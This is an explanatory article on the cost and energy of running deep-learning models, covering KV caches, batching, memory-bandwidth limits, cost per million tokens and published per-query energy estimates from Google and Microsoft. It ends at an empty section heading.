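# The cost of running deep-learning models: throughput, energy per query and the economics of serving

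## What is inference, and how is its cost counted?

Inference means running a trained neural network on new inputs to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's reply, a translation or a label on a photograph. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. It multiplies its inputs by numbers called parameters, or weights. During training, a developer repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good enough. The parameters stay fixed during inference.

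A developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. The operator pays for inference on every request, so that cost grows with use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $50 million to train and a tenth of a cent per request to run. Total spending on inference would equal the training cost after 50 billion requests, which a service handling a billion requests a day would reach in 50 days.

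People state the cost of inference in dollars, watts, watt-hours, joules, and tokens or frames per second, and they often confuse these units. Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, a work-in-progress draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force website, notes that even "throughput" and "tokens per second" have no standard meaning across the field. Understanding what the machine does with a request clears up most of the confusion.

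### The path of a request

The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips built for neural networks. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their original use) and Google's TPU. An accelerator also needs memory, a power supply, a network connection and an ordinary processor to send it work. A node is one server containing all of this, often with eight accelerators.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, used a smaller node, with two Intel processors and four Nvidia A100 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. The GPUs' memory has to hold the model's parameters. One test model, Llama-3-8B, has 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. It is a dense model, meaning that every token passes through all the parameters. Another, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model with 30.5 billion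 parameters. At each expert layer, a routing step picks 8 of 128 blocks of parameters, called experts, for each token, so only 3.3 billion parameters are active at a time. The model therefore needs as much memory as a dense model of its full size, but does roughly as much arithmetic as a much smaller one.

Software first splits the text of a request to a language model into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. The request then waits in a queue until the serving software adds it to a batch, the group of requests that an accelerator processes together. Batching lets each read of the model's parameters from memory serve many users, which is a large part of why shared services are cheap.

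The model then processes the whole input in parallel, a stage called prefill. Each layer has an attention step, which lets a token use information from the tokens before it. For every input token, this step computes two sets of numbers, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

Decode produces every output token after the first, one per step. Each step takes in only the newest token, reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens from the KV cache, and adds the new token's keys and values to it. Without the cache, the model would recompute the keys and values for the entire text at every step. In this basic form of decoding, an answer of 500 tokens takes one prefill and 499 decode steps, and no step can start before the previous one has finished.

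The share of time spent on prefill and decode depends on the request. When Wang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write 128 tokens, decode took most of the time for short inputs, and prefill overtook it at around 2,000 input tokens. A cost "per query" therefore means little without token counts. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (2026) uses a completed request with a stated number of input and output tokens as its basic unit. The processing time is the number of input tokens times the prefill time per token, plus the number of output tokens times the decode time per token. Multiplying that time by the power allocated to the request gives its energy.

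A vision network that looks for pedestrians in a street camera's pictures processes each frame in one pass, with no decode loop or KV cache. Software first scales the frame to a fixed size, for example 640 by 640 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 1.2 million numbers. The network's first layers apply small filters to pick out edges and textures, later layers combine those into larger shapes, and the last layer outputs rectangles, each with a score for how likely it is to contain a person. A final step removes duplicate rectangles. In most such networks, the arithmetic is the same for an empty street as for a crowded one, so a frame is a much steadier unit of work than a chatbot query. The batch is often a single frame, because waiting to collect several would add delay.

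### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy. One watt is one joule per second, so a watt-hour is 3,600 joules and a kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million. Electricity companies bill households for energy, while chip makers and data-centre builders tend to talk about power.

Knowing that a server draws 8 kilowatts is no help in pricing an answer until someone counts the answers. As Uptime Institute's *The problem with energy per token* (2026) points out, the same cluster can deliver very different amounts of output depending on how its operator configures and uses it. Dividing power by output per second gives the energy of one unit of work:

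- energy per token (joules) = power (watts) / throughput (tokens per second)
- energy per frame (joules) = power (watts) / frames per second

Dividing power in watts by throughput in tokens or frames per second gives joules per token or joules per frame. The inverse for tokens is tokens per joule, which equals tokens per second per watt. In a worked example published by O'Reilly, a customer-service bot generates 3,000 tokens per second on 1,000 watts, or 3 tokens per joule. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend tokens per joule to operators with a capped electricity supply, because they can use it to work out how many users a site can serve.

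*GreenBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models on an Apple computer, calculates energy per token by multiplying power by the time per token. This matches the formula above as long as the machine handles one request at a time. On a server with 400 requests in progress, the same calculation gives a figure 400 times too high if the time is the gap between tokens that one user sees, because the other 399 users also receive a token in that gap.

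The power figure also depends on where it is measured. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) allows for readings from the GPU's own sensors, the whole server or the rack. People outside the company that runs a model can seldom take any of these readings, so they have to estimate. *Token Arena* (2026) estimates energy per token by multiplying the hardware's rated power by an assumed utilisation and an allowance for the data centre's overheads, then dividing by tokens per second. It assumes 70% utilisation where the vendor discloses nothing; if the true figure were 40%, the estimate would be 75% too high. A chip's rated power can also understate the total, because memory, networking, ordinary processors, conversion losses and cooling all add to it, as noted in *Thermal design power*, a glossary entry by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks AI chips.

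Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computers. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centres key performance indicators* (2025) defines it over a continuous twelve months. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads add a fifth to the energy the computers use. A data centre with a low PUE can still produce expensive tokens, because the ratio does not measure how much useful work the computers do.

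A measurement boundary is the list of equipment whose energy a figure includes. It can cover only the accelerator, or also include the host processor, idle standby machines and the data centre's overheads. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute tenfold differences between published estimates for similar tasks to the lack of an agreed boundary.

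### Throughput, latency and interactivity

Throughput is a system's total output per second across all its users, measured in tokens or frames. Latency is how long one request takes. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. A full bus, for example, moves more people per hour than a taxi but takes longer to get each of them home.

For a streamed answer, latency has two parts that users notice separately. Time to first token covers the queue, the prefill and any network delay. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that, which Gaikwad defines as

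time per output token = (total latency − time to first token) / (output tokens − 1)

Gaikwad also asks testers to state where they measured. Times measured on the user's computer include the trip across the network, unlike those measured on the server.

Interactivity is the number of tokens per second that a single user receives once the answer has started. It equals 1,000 divided by the time per output token in milliseconds, so 20 milliseconds per token means 50 tokens per second. Throughput and interactivity are both measured in tokens per second, and confusing them is probably the easiest mistake to make in this subject. A larger batch usually raises throughput and lowers interactivity. According to SemiAnalysis' *Interactivity*, comparing two chips at different levels of interactivity can make the worse chip look better.

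Benchmark designers handle the trade-off between throughput and the speed each user gets in two ways. One is to set a minimum speed for users and measure throughput while meeting it. For the open model GPT-OSS, MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, requires that 99% of requests in its "interactive" test get a first token within 2 seconds and later tokens at most 15 milliseconds apart on average, or about 67 tokens per second for each user. The "server" test allows 3 seconds and 80 milliseconds, or 12.5 tokens per second. The other way is to publish the whole trade-off. In the newer MLPerf Endpoints benchmark, MLCommons (2026) plots throughput against interactivity at many load levels. It draws the result as steps between measured points because a smooth line would suggest speeds that no machine had reached.

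A vision system that finishes 50 frames per second still takes 80 milliseconds to return each result if it has four frames in progress at once. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 2.4 metres in that time.

### Production cost and price

Production cost is what an operator spends to generate a token, and price is what a customer pays for it. The usual starting point for production cost is the total cost of ownership of an accelerator: its purchase, electricity, cooling, networking and upkeep, spread over the hours of its working life. SemiAnalysis' *Cost per million tokens* gives the conversion:

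dollars per million tokens = dollars per accelerator-hour × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second per accelerator)

In a cost per million tokens, "tokens" can mean output tokens alone or input and output together. In one of MLCommons' GPT-OSS workloads, which summarises medical articles, the average request has 5,000 input tokens and 1,250 output tokens. Counting all 6,250 gives a cost per million one-fifth as high as counting only the output, for the same machine doing the same work. Token counts also depend on the model, because each model family splits text differently, so two models can use different numbers of tokens for the same paragraph.

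Providers commonly list separate prices for input tokens, output tokens and cached input, for which the system can reuse prefill it has already done. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of delivering the service. One company's price can also be another's cost. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* distinguishes what a chip costs the company that designed it from what a customer pays to buy or rent it, and the two amounts can differ greatly. Any cost per token therefore needs a note on whose cost it is.

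### The units at work

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate all the units. A node with eight accelerators serves a language model to 400 users at once, and each user receives 40 tokens per second. A small computer beside a street camera runs a vision network on 50 frames per second, one frame at a time.

| | Text model (node) | Camera network |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 8,000 W | 10 W |
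| Throughput | 16,000 tokens/s | 50 frames/s |
| Energy per unit | 0.5 J per token | 0.2 J per frame |
| Energy per million units | 0.14 kWh | 0.056 kWh |
| Cost per hour | $24 ($3 per accelerator) | $0.0124 |
| Cost per million units | $0.42 | $0.07 |

A 500-token answer from the text model uses 250 joules, or 0.07 watt-hours, and costs about 0.02 cents. If the first token takes 0.6 seconds and the others follow 25 milliseconds apart, the user has the full answer after 13 seconds.

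The energy per token depends on where it is measured. If the accelerators draw 5,600 of the node's 8,000 watts and the data centre has a PUE of 1.2, the same token uses 0.35 joules by the chips' own sensors, 0.5 at the node and 0.6 at the site's electricity meter. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity accounts for 1.7 cents of the 42 cents that a million tokens cost, and most of the rest pays for the hardware.

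The operator can also lower the cost per token without buying hardware by enlarging the batch. With 800 users in the batch, each might receive 25 tokens per second instead of 40. Throughput rises to 20,000 tokens per second and the cost falls to 33 cents per million tokens, but the 500-token answer now takes almost 21 seconds. The cost per token also depends on demand. At a price of $1 per million tokens, the original node earns a gross margin of 58% when it is always full. If customers use only half its capacity, the node produces half as many tokens for nearly the same hourly cost, so the cost rises to about 83 cents per million and the margin drops to 17%.

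The camera's hourly cost is the price of a $300 computer spread over three years, plus a tenth of a cent for electricity. PUE does not apply because there is no data centre, but the boundary question remains, because the 10 watts may or may not include the camera's sensor and the losses in its power supply. Idle time also raises the energy used per frame. If the camera delivers only 25 frames per second and the computer's draw falls to 7 watts, each frame uses 0.28 joules, 40% more than before, because the computer uses part of that power just to stay on.

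## Why do memory traffic and batch size set the cost of a token?

An accelerator's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth limit how many tokens it can produce in an hour, and therefore set the minimum cost of each token. During decode, memory bandwidth is usually the tighter limit, and the main way to produce more tokens despite it is to increase the batch size.

### Two limits on speed

For each token, a language model performs about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, or about 16 billion operations for Llama-3-8B. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs*. At that rate, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds.

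The chip also has to fetch the parameters, which sit in separate memory chips beside the processor because the processor's own storage is far too small for 16 gigabytes. Every decode step reads all of them again. At the H100's memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second, reading them once takes 4.8 milliseconds, about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. With a single user, the arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

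With 100 users in the batch, the arithmetic takes 1.6 milliseconds, but the chip still reads the weights only once. All 100 users get their next token after roughly the same 4.8 milliseconds, and each token costs about a hundredth as much. The KV cache complicates this, because each user has a separate one and the chip has to read them all. For a step that produces one token per user:

- arithmetic time = 2 × active parameters × batch size / operations per second
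- memory time = (bytes of weights + batch size × context length × cache bytes per token) / memory bandwidth

Context length is the number of tokens the model has read and written so far in a request. A chip can fetch data and compute at the same time, so the step takes at least as long as the slower of the two. Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, used almost the same equations in a 2026 lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and estimated that serving users without batching can cost a thousand times more.

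### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs per byte it moves to or from memory. The roofline model, which Williams and colleagues introduced in 2009, uses it to calculate the highest speed a chip can reach. In the form given in *GQLA* (2026):

operations per second ≤ the smaller of (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth) and (the chip's peak arithmetic rate)

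On a graph, the limit rises in a straight line as intensity increases, then turns flat. The corner is at the peak arithmetic rate divided by the memory bandwidth. For an H100 at 16 bits, that is 990 trillion operations per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second, or about 295 operations per byte. Below the corner, memory bandwidth limits the speed, so faster arithmetic would not help.

A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and needs two operations per token. Ignoring the KV cache, decode performs one operation per byte for each request in the batch, so its arithmetic intensity equals the batch size. On an H100, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 295 simultaneous requests. The threshold is about the same for 8-bit weights and arithmetic, because decode then performs twice as many operations per byte, but the chip also performs twice as many per second.

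The threshold varies by chip. *GQLA* puts the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, at 295 operations per byte too, but the H20-3e at about 31. The H20-3e has more memory bandwidth than the H800 but about a seventh of its arithmetic throughput, because US export rules restrict its computing power.

A mixture-of-experts model needs a much larger batch. Each expert processes only some of the tokens, but a large batch uses nearly all the experts, so the chip has to read nearly all the weights. Pope's rule of thumb for the batch size is 300 requests times the ratio of total to active parameters, which is about 2,800 requests for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Pope told Patel that operators often use a batch two or three times larger than this because real machines fall short of their theoretical speeds.

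Prefill reaches the arithmetic limit at a much smaller batch size than decode. A prompt of 2,000 tokens puts 2,000 tokens through each weight in one pass, so even one user can far exceed the threshold of 295. Wang and colleagues measured the difference on an A100 running Llama-3-8B. During prefill, the main matrix multiplications spent about 37% of their stalled time waiting for busy arithmetic units. That share fell to 3–4% in decode, where waiting for memory was the main cause of delay. The arithmetic intensity of the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's weights, was about twelve times lower in decode than in prefill.

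Image networks reuse their weights within a single picture. A layer that applies its filters at 160 by 160 positions uses each weight 25,600 times per frame. The chip also moves intermediate results between layers, so the arithmetic intensity is far below 25,600, but it is usually much higher than in single-user decode. Image and video generators likewise work on all parts of a picture at once, and Baseten's *Calculating Inference Bottlenecks* classes them, like prefill, as limited by arithmetic. Batching reduces the cost of these workloads much less than it reduces the cost of a chatbot.

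### How long contexts shrink the batch

The size of the KV cache follows from the model's design. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers. Each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values for every token, one pair for each "key-value head", and each key or value consists of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, or two bytes per number:

2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes per token

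This adds up over a long text, though it seems small next to 140 gigabytes of weights. For a 64K-token prompt, about the length of a 200-page book, MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* gives 20 gibibytes (21.5 gigabytes), which matches the formula.

The table below applies the two equations to this model on a node of eight H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights leave 500 of the node's 640 gigabytes for KV caches. The figures are upper limits that assume perfect use of bandwidth, no other demands on memory and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

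| Context per user | Cache per user | Users that fit | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 0.66 GB | 763 | 32,000 | $0.14 |
| 8,000 tokens | 2.6 GB | 190 | 8,000 | $0.56 |
| 32,000 tokens | 10.5 GB | 47 | 2,000 | $2.2 |
| 128,000 tokens | 42 GB | 11 | 490 | $9 |

Users with long and short contexts would get tokens at about the same speed, 42 to 45 per second, because in every row the node reads nearly all its memory once per step, which takes up to 24 milliseconds. Pope gives about 20 milliseconds as a common step time for the same reason. The step time is roughly the memory's capacity divided by its bandwidth, and that ratio has stayed similar over many generations of memory. The price differs because the number of users sharing each step differs.

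The threshold of 295 requests also stops holding when contexts are long. In a larger batch, more users share each read of the weights, but every user adds a cache to read. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) shows that arithmetic intensity therefore approaches a ceiling as the batch grows, and that the ceiling falls as the context gets longer. For Llama 3.1 70B with 8,000 tokens of context, each new token needs 140 billion operations on the weights and 2.6 gigabytes of cache reads. Even an infinite batch would reach only about 53 operations per byte, or slightly more with the arithmetic of attention included. Beyond roughly 1,500 tokens of context, no batch size would bring this model to the H100's arithmetic limit.

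Accepting slower responses therefore saves money only up to a point. Pope told Patel that a "slow mode" with very large batches would not be much cheaper than normal service, because each request needs its own cache reads and arithmetic. Requests in a batch share the weight reads, so once those are a small part of the total cost, a larger batch saves little more.

### Why real machines miss the memory limit

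At the other extreme, a provider can give one user a whole node. An August article in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) calculates the speed limit for GLM-5, an open mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, in this case. A node with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can read 64 terabytes per second from memory. At 4 bits per weight, GLM-5 must read about 21 gigabytes of weights per token, which limits it to 3,047 tokens per second. At 8 bits it must read 42 gigabytes, which halves the limit to about 1,520.

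| Tokens per second for one user | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| Memory limit, eight B200s | 3,047 | about 1,520 |
| Fastest result with conventional software | 256 | 136 |
| TileRT software, eight B200s | not supported | 494 |

Conventional software thus reached 8–9% of the limit at either precision. The comparison is rough because some of the fastest conventional results came from systems other than eight-B200 nodes, and some used a technique that can produce several tokens per step. Either difference could make conventional software look better than it would under the limit's assumptions.

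SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to delays between pieces of work. A GPU runs a model as thousands of small programs called kernels, and each one has to start, wait for earlier results, write its output to memory and shut down. These delays hardly matter when a step takes 40 milliseconds, but at 3,000 tokens per second the whole step has to finish in a third of a millisecond. Memory bandwidth has risen two- to threefold per GPU generation, but the delay before the first byte arrives has not improved. TileRT gets closer to the limit by compiling the whole decode process into one kernel that keeps running, but each decode node then handles only one request at a time. At $2 per GPU-hour, 494 tokens per second on eight GPUs costs $9 per million tokens, excluding the separate machines that do the prefill.

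Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested part of this explanation on smaller models. Running Qwen-2.5-7B for one user with 2,048 tokens of context, Nvidia's inexpensive L4 GPU reached about 81% of the speed that its memory bandwidth allows, while the H100 reached only 27%. The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4 but was only about four times as fast. Chen then used CUDA Graphs, which records the sequence of kernels and replays it with a single command, so the CPU doesn't have to launch each kernel separately. This made the H100 26% faster and the L4 3% faster.

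Most of the H100's gap must have causes other than launch overhead, because the 26% gain from CUDA Graphs raises the H100 only from 27% to about 34% of the limit. Chen attributes the gap to launch overhead, but TileRT's results suggest that the boundaries between kernels on the GPU itself, which CUDA Graphs leaves in place, are another cause.

### What faster answers cost

Most services operate between the two extremes, and the operator chooses where by setting the batch size. SemiAnalysis published a curve for one configuration on which raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second for each user cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the cost of a million tokens is:

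- at 25 tokens per second per user: $2 × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × 5,900) = $0.09
- at 260 tokens per second per user: $2 × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × 200) = $2.78

Tokens that arrive ten times faster cost about 30 times more to produce on the same hardware. If the throughput figures include input tokens, output tokens alone cost more than estimated at both speeds.

The cost rises faster than the speed because each step serves fewer users and spends a smaller share of its time reading their caches. To deliver 260 tokens per second, a step has to finish in about 4 milliseconds instead of 40, unless it produces several tokens at once. That leaves time to read far fewer users' caches. Reading the weights and waiting between kernels then take up most of the step, and few users share that time.

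According to mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference*, many providers sell the same model as both a cheap service with large batches, at perhaps 30–80 tokens per second, and a more expensive one above 100 tokens per second. Some also offer a discount to customers who can wait up to 24 hours, because their requests give the provider work to fill quiet hours.

### What batching does to energy

The largest set of energy measurements on this question is the ML.ENERGY study of January 2026, by Chung and colleagues. They ran 46 models on 7 tasks, including conversation, problem solving, code completion, and image and video generation. They varied the batch size and the number of GPUs, which produced 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs. For language models, they used vLLM, a serving program common in production, and divided the energy used while the batch was full by the number of tokens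 generated in that period.

The measurements cover GPU energy only. Chung and colleagues attribute 50–70% of a data centre's power to accelerators, so energy for the whole site would be about 1.4 to 2 times as high. They also measured at steady state, which excludes quiet hours, when a real service runs with half-empty batches.

Larger batches cut energy per token by a factor of 3 to 5. Energy falls less than weight reads per token do, because a busier GPU draws more power and every user still needs separate arithmetic and cache reads. A small mixture-of-experts model for code approached its lowest energy per token at a batch of around 512. For DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, energy per token was still falling with batch size when the eight B200s running it ran out of memory.

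Memory capacity can therefore matter as much as speed. GPT-OSS 120B fitted on one H100 but left room for a batch of only 64. Spreading it over two H100s allowed a batch of 2,048 and cut the lowest achievable energy per token by 68%, even though twice as many GPUs drew power. On B200s, which have 180 gigabytes of memory each, one GPU could handle a batch of 3,072, and adding a second only added overhead.

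For the same reason, tests that run one request at a time give poor estimates of energy use in large services. Chung and colleagues criticise Hugging Face's AI Energy Score, a public rating of models, for fixing the batch size at one.

### Static power and the energy of moving data

A chip draws static power whenever it is on, regardless of how much work it does, and dynamic power that rises with activity in its arithmetic and memory circuits. Even when it spends most of a step waiting for memory, it draws static power throughout. A larger batch divides the step's static energy among more tokens.

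Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, separated the effects of time and data movement statistically. They measured three dense models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two recent Nvidia GPUs, the GH200 and the GB300, and fitted this equation:

energy per token = a × (gigabytes of weights / batch size) + b × (gigabytes of KV cache) + P × (seconds per token) + a small constant

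Here, seconds per token is the time a step takes divided by the number of tokens it produces for all users. On the GH200, a was about 0.12 joules per gigabyte and b about 0.18 joules per gigabyte. P was about 139 watts on the GH200 and about 200 watts on the GB300. The equation predicted average energy to within 4% for batch sizes and contexts not used to fit it. In separate tests on the GH200, the data read from memory matched the weights divided by batch size, plus the KV cache, to within about 0.2% on average, which strongly supports the memory equation above.

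For Qwen2.5-7B at a batch of 12 and about 6,000 tokens of context, Niu and colleagues measured 0.32 joules per token. Their coefficients attribute about 0.14 joules of that to reading weights, 0.06 to reading the cache and 0.11 to elapsed time. This split is a statistical estimate because the parts weren't measured separately, and the time coefficient, P, is not a measurement of idle power. The estimate suggests that around a third of the energy depended on how long the work took. Roughly doubling the batch cut total energy per token by 33–47% across the models and GPUs they tested.

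The same coefficients show how much energy it takes to move data. At 0.12 joules per gigabyte, reading a two-byte weight takes about 240 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. An H100 that draws its full 700 watts while performing 990 trillion operations per second uses at most 0.7 picojoules per operation, so the multiplication and addition for that weight take at most 1.4 picojoules. Fetching the weight therefore takes as much energy as using it for about 170 tokens. This is mostly because the data has to travel along wires from separate memory chips, and charging a longer wire takes more energy.

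*Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (2026) reports a similar energy per byte from direct measurements of cache reads. For each attention layer of OPT-175B, an older and very large model, reading the cache took about 5.8 microjoules per earlier token. Each layer stores about 49 kilobytes per token, so this also comes to roughly 0.12 joules per gigabyte, including static power. The measured energy per byte was almost identical on an A100, an H200 and a B200, even though the newer GPUs read the cache much faster.

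### Energy and context length

The energy needed to read the cache for each new token grows with the length of the context, and batching does not reduce it. In OPT-175B, reading a 32,000-token cache takes about 18 joules per new token. Llama 3.1 70B stores about a fourteenth as much per token because groups of attention heads share keys and values. At 0.12 to 0.18 joules per gigabyte, reading its cache for the same context would take 1.3 to 1.9 joules per new token.

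With short contexts, the effect of context length on energy is hard to see. Wang and colleagues generated 256 tokens on an A100 after inputs of 16 to 2,048 tokens, and the energy stayed within 2% of 440 joules. They ran one small request at a time, so reading the weights used most of the energy.

*Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (Chkir, Danish and colleagues, 2026) compared attention designs, also on an A100. Lengthening the context from 128 to 1,800 tokens raised energy per token by 17–18% in two models whose attention heads each keep their own keys and values, but by only 3–4% in two models whose heads share them. The paper attributes the smaller rise partly to a "sliding window" in one of the latter models, Mistral-7B, which limits how many earlier tokens each token can draw on. But that window is 4,096 tokens long, so it could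 not have affected a test with 1,800.

Their batch results fit the memory equation better. For OPT-1.3B, one of the models without sharing, increasing the batch from one request to eight cut energy per token by 84% at 128 tokens of context but by only 67% at 1,800. An efficient service would probably save less, because the test software was slow. OPT-1.3B took 11 milliseconds per step, although an A100 can read the model's weights in less than 2.

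Software can also make a longer context use more energy than the extra memory reads explain. In Niu and colleagues' tests, lengthening Qwen2.5-7B's context from about 6,000 to 10,000 tokens at a batch size of 12 nearly doubled the energy per token, from 0.32 to 0.61 joules. By their coefficients, the extra cache reads account for only about 0.04 joules of the increase. Most of the rest came from longer step times, which jumped once a context passed 8,192 tokens, apparently because the serving software stopped replaying recorded kernels and went back to launching them one by one. Lengthening the context by another 4,000 tokens added only 0.03 joules per token.

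Long answers build up their own context. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) counts the cache entries that a model reads over a whole answer as

output tokens × input tokens + output tokens × (output tokens − 1) / 2

After a 100-token prompt, generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 600,000 cache reads. Generating a 10,000-token answer takes about 51 million, or 85 times as many reads for ten times the length.

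Reusing a stored KV cache avoids repeating the prefill, but each decode step must still read the cache for the full context, and the time this takes grows in proportion to the context's length. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) makes this point in a study of coding agents, where the median request had a context of about 153,000 tokens. Timing tests with single requests supported the linear relationship, but the slope was harder to predict. It was within 3% of the value calculated from the cache's size in bytes for Qwen3-8B, but three times the calculated value for Llama 3.3 70B.

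## How much electricity does a chatbot query use?

In 2025, an ordinary text query to a large chatbot used roughly 0.2 to 0.4 watt-hours of electricity. Google measured 0.24 watt-hours, OpenAI stated 0.34, and outside estimates that assume busy servers mostly fall in the same range. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.3 watt-hours costs 0.003 cents. The average US household uses over 28,000 watt-hours a day, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025), so a hundred queries a day would add about 0.1%.

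Many articles still quote 3 watt-hours per query, and some laboratory tests give more than 1. Most of the gap comes from differences in answer length, how many users share each server and which equipment is counted.

### Google's measurement

Google published its figure in August 2025, the first from a large provider's own production machines. Elsworth and colleagues, who all work at Google, measured the energy behind text prompts to Gemini Apps, the company's chatbot, in May 2025. They listed every language model that serves the app, including the supporting models that classify, rank and route prompts. Google's internal records show which machines run each model and when, and sensors at the power supplies record what the accelerators and their host computers draw. For each model, they added up three quantities over all machines and hours:

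- total energy = machine power × time allocated to the model × PUE
- overhead energy = machine power × time allocated to the model × (PUE − 1)
- idle energy = idle power × idle time

Elsworth and colleagues subtracted overhead and idle energy from the total to get the energy used by active machines. They split this between accelerators and hosts according to the power each drew, then divided every component by the number of prompts in the same period, which was at least a day.

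They also calculated a narrower figure to imitate a typical laboratory benchmark. It counts only the energy used by accelerators in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt.

| Watt-hours per median prompt | Whole fleet | Most efficient tenth of data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
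| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The narrow figure is the 0.10 watt-hours for accelerators in the table's right-hand column. The full figure is 2.4 times as high because it includes equipment the narrow figure leaves out, which multiplies the result by about 1.7, and less efficient sites, which multiply it by another 1.4.

The full figure still excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the internet connection between user and data centre. Elsworth and colleagues also omit the network inside the data centre because they estimate its share is negligible for a text prompt.

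The published median is one model's average energy per prompt. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this average for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the average for the model that handled the middle prompt in that order. They did not measure the energy of each prompt individually.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of prompts go to a small model averaging 0.1 watt-hours, 50% to a medium one averaging 0.24 and 20% to a large one averaging 2. The median prompt goes to the medium model, so the median is 0.24 watt-hours, while the mean is 0.55. The large model could use ten times as much energy without changing the median. If the small model's share rose to 55%, the median would drop to 0.1 even though no model had become more efficient. Such a shift could account for part of any change in the median over time, including the 33-fold fall that Google reports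 for the preceding year.

### Microsoft's estimate

Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, took a different approach. They work at Microsoft, but they did not measure Microsoft's services. They calculated what large open models would use on well-filled servers, with this equation:

energy per query (watt-hours) = (PUE / 3.6) × node power (kilowatts) × output tokens / node throughput (tokens per second)

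The 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. The full equation has one more term, an efficiency factor for future improvements, which equals 1 in the baseline.

Node power is what a server with eight H100s draws in steady use. The server's maximum is 10.2 kilowatts, and Oviedo and colleagues assume it draws about 70% of that, or 7.14 kilowatts, with a likely range of 40–90%. PUE ranges from 1.05 to 1.40. Every query has 500 input tokens, and the number of output tokens varies around a median of 300. Throughput comes from published benchmarks, mostly Nvidia's, of servers under full load.

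This example uses an illustrative throughput of 2,300 tokens per second and a PUE of 1.2. For 500 input and 2,000 output tokens, benchmarks of the three largest models range from 1,300 to 5,200 tokens per second.

- energy per token at the node: 7,140 watts / 2,300 tokens per second = 3.1 joules
- energy for 300 tokens: 931 joules
- with data-centre overhead: 931 × 1.2 = 1,118 joules, or 0.31 watt-hours

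Oviedo and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times with random values for answer length, power and PUE. For three models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was also 0.31 watt-hours, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60. The medians for individual models varied more widely, from 0.06 watt-hours for Mixtral 8x22B and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.39 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.63 for DeepSeek-R1.

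A long input, such as an article pasted into a chatbot for a summary, can also raise the energy of a query well above these values. In Nvidia's benchmarks of Llama 3.1 405B, throughput was 3,662 tokens per second with 500 input and 2,000 output tokens, but 579 with 5,000 input and 500 output tokens. If these figures count output tokens, as the equation assumes, a 500-token answer uses about 0.3 watt-hours at the higher throughput and 2 at the lower.

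The estimate also assumes that every node always has as many requests as it can handle. Real demand falls at night, and operators keep spare machines for peaks and failures. Oviedo and colleagues allow for this only when they calculate totals for a whole service, which they multiply by 1.31. That factor combines 8% for uneven demand, 10% for networking and 10% for spare nodes. Google's 0.24 watt-hours already includes idle machines but not networking, so a closer comparison would raise Microsoft's median to about 0.37 watt-hours.

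A small provider with little traffic could be much further from saturation. In the paper's power model, a node draws 2.7 kilowatts when idle and 11.3 at full load. At a tenth of full load, it would draw about 3.6 kilowatts, so each query would use roughly three times as much energy as at full load.

### Other published figures

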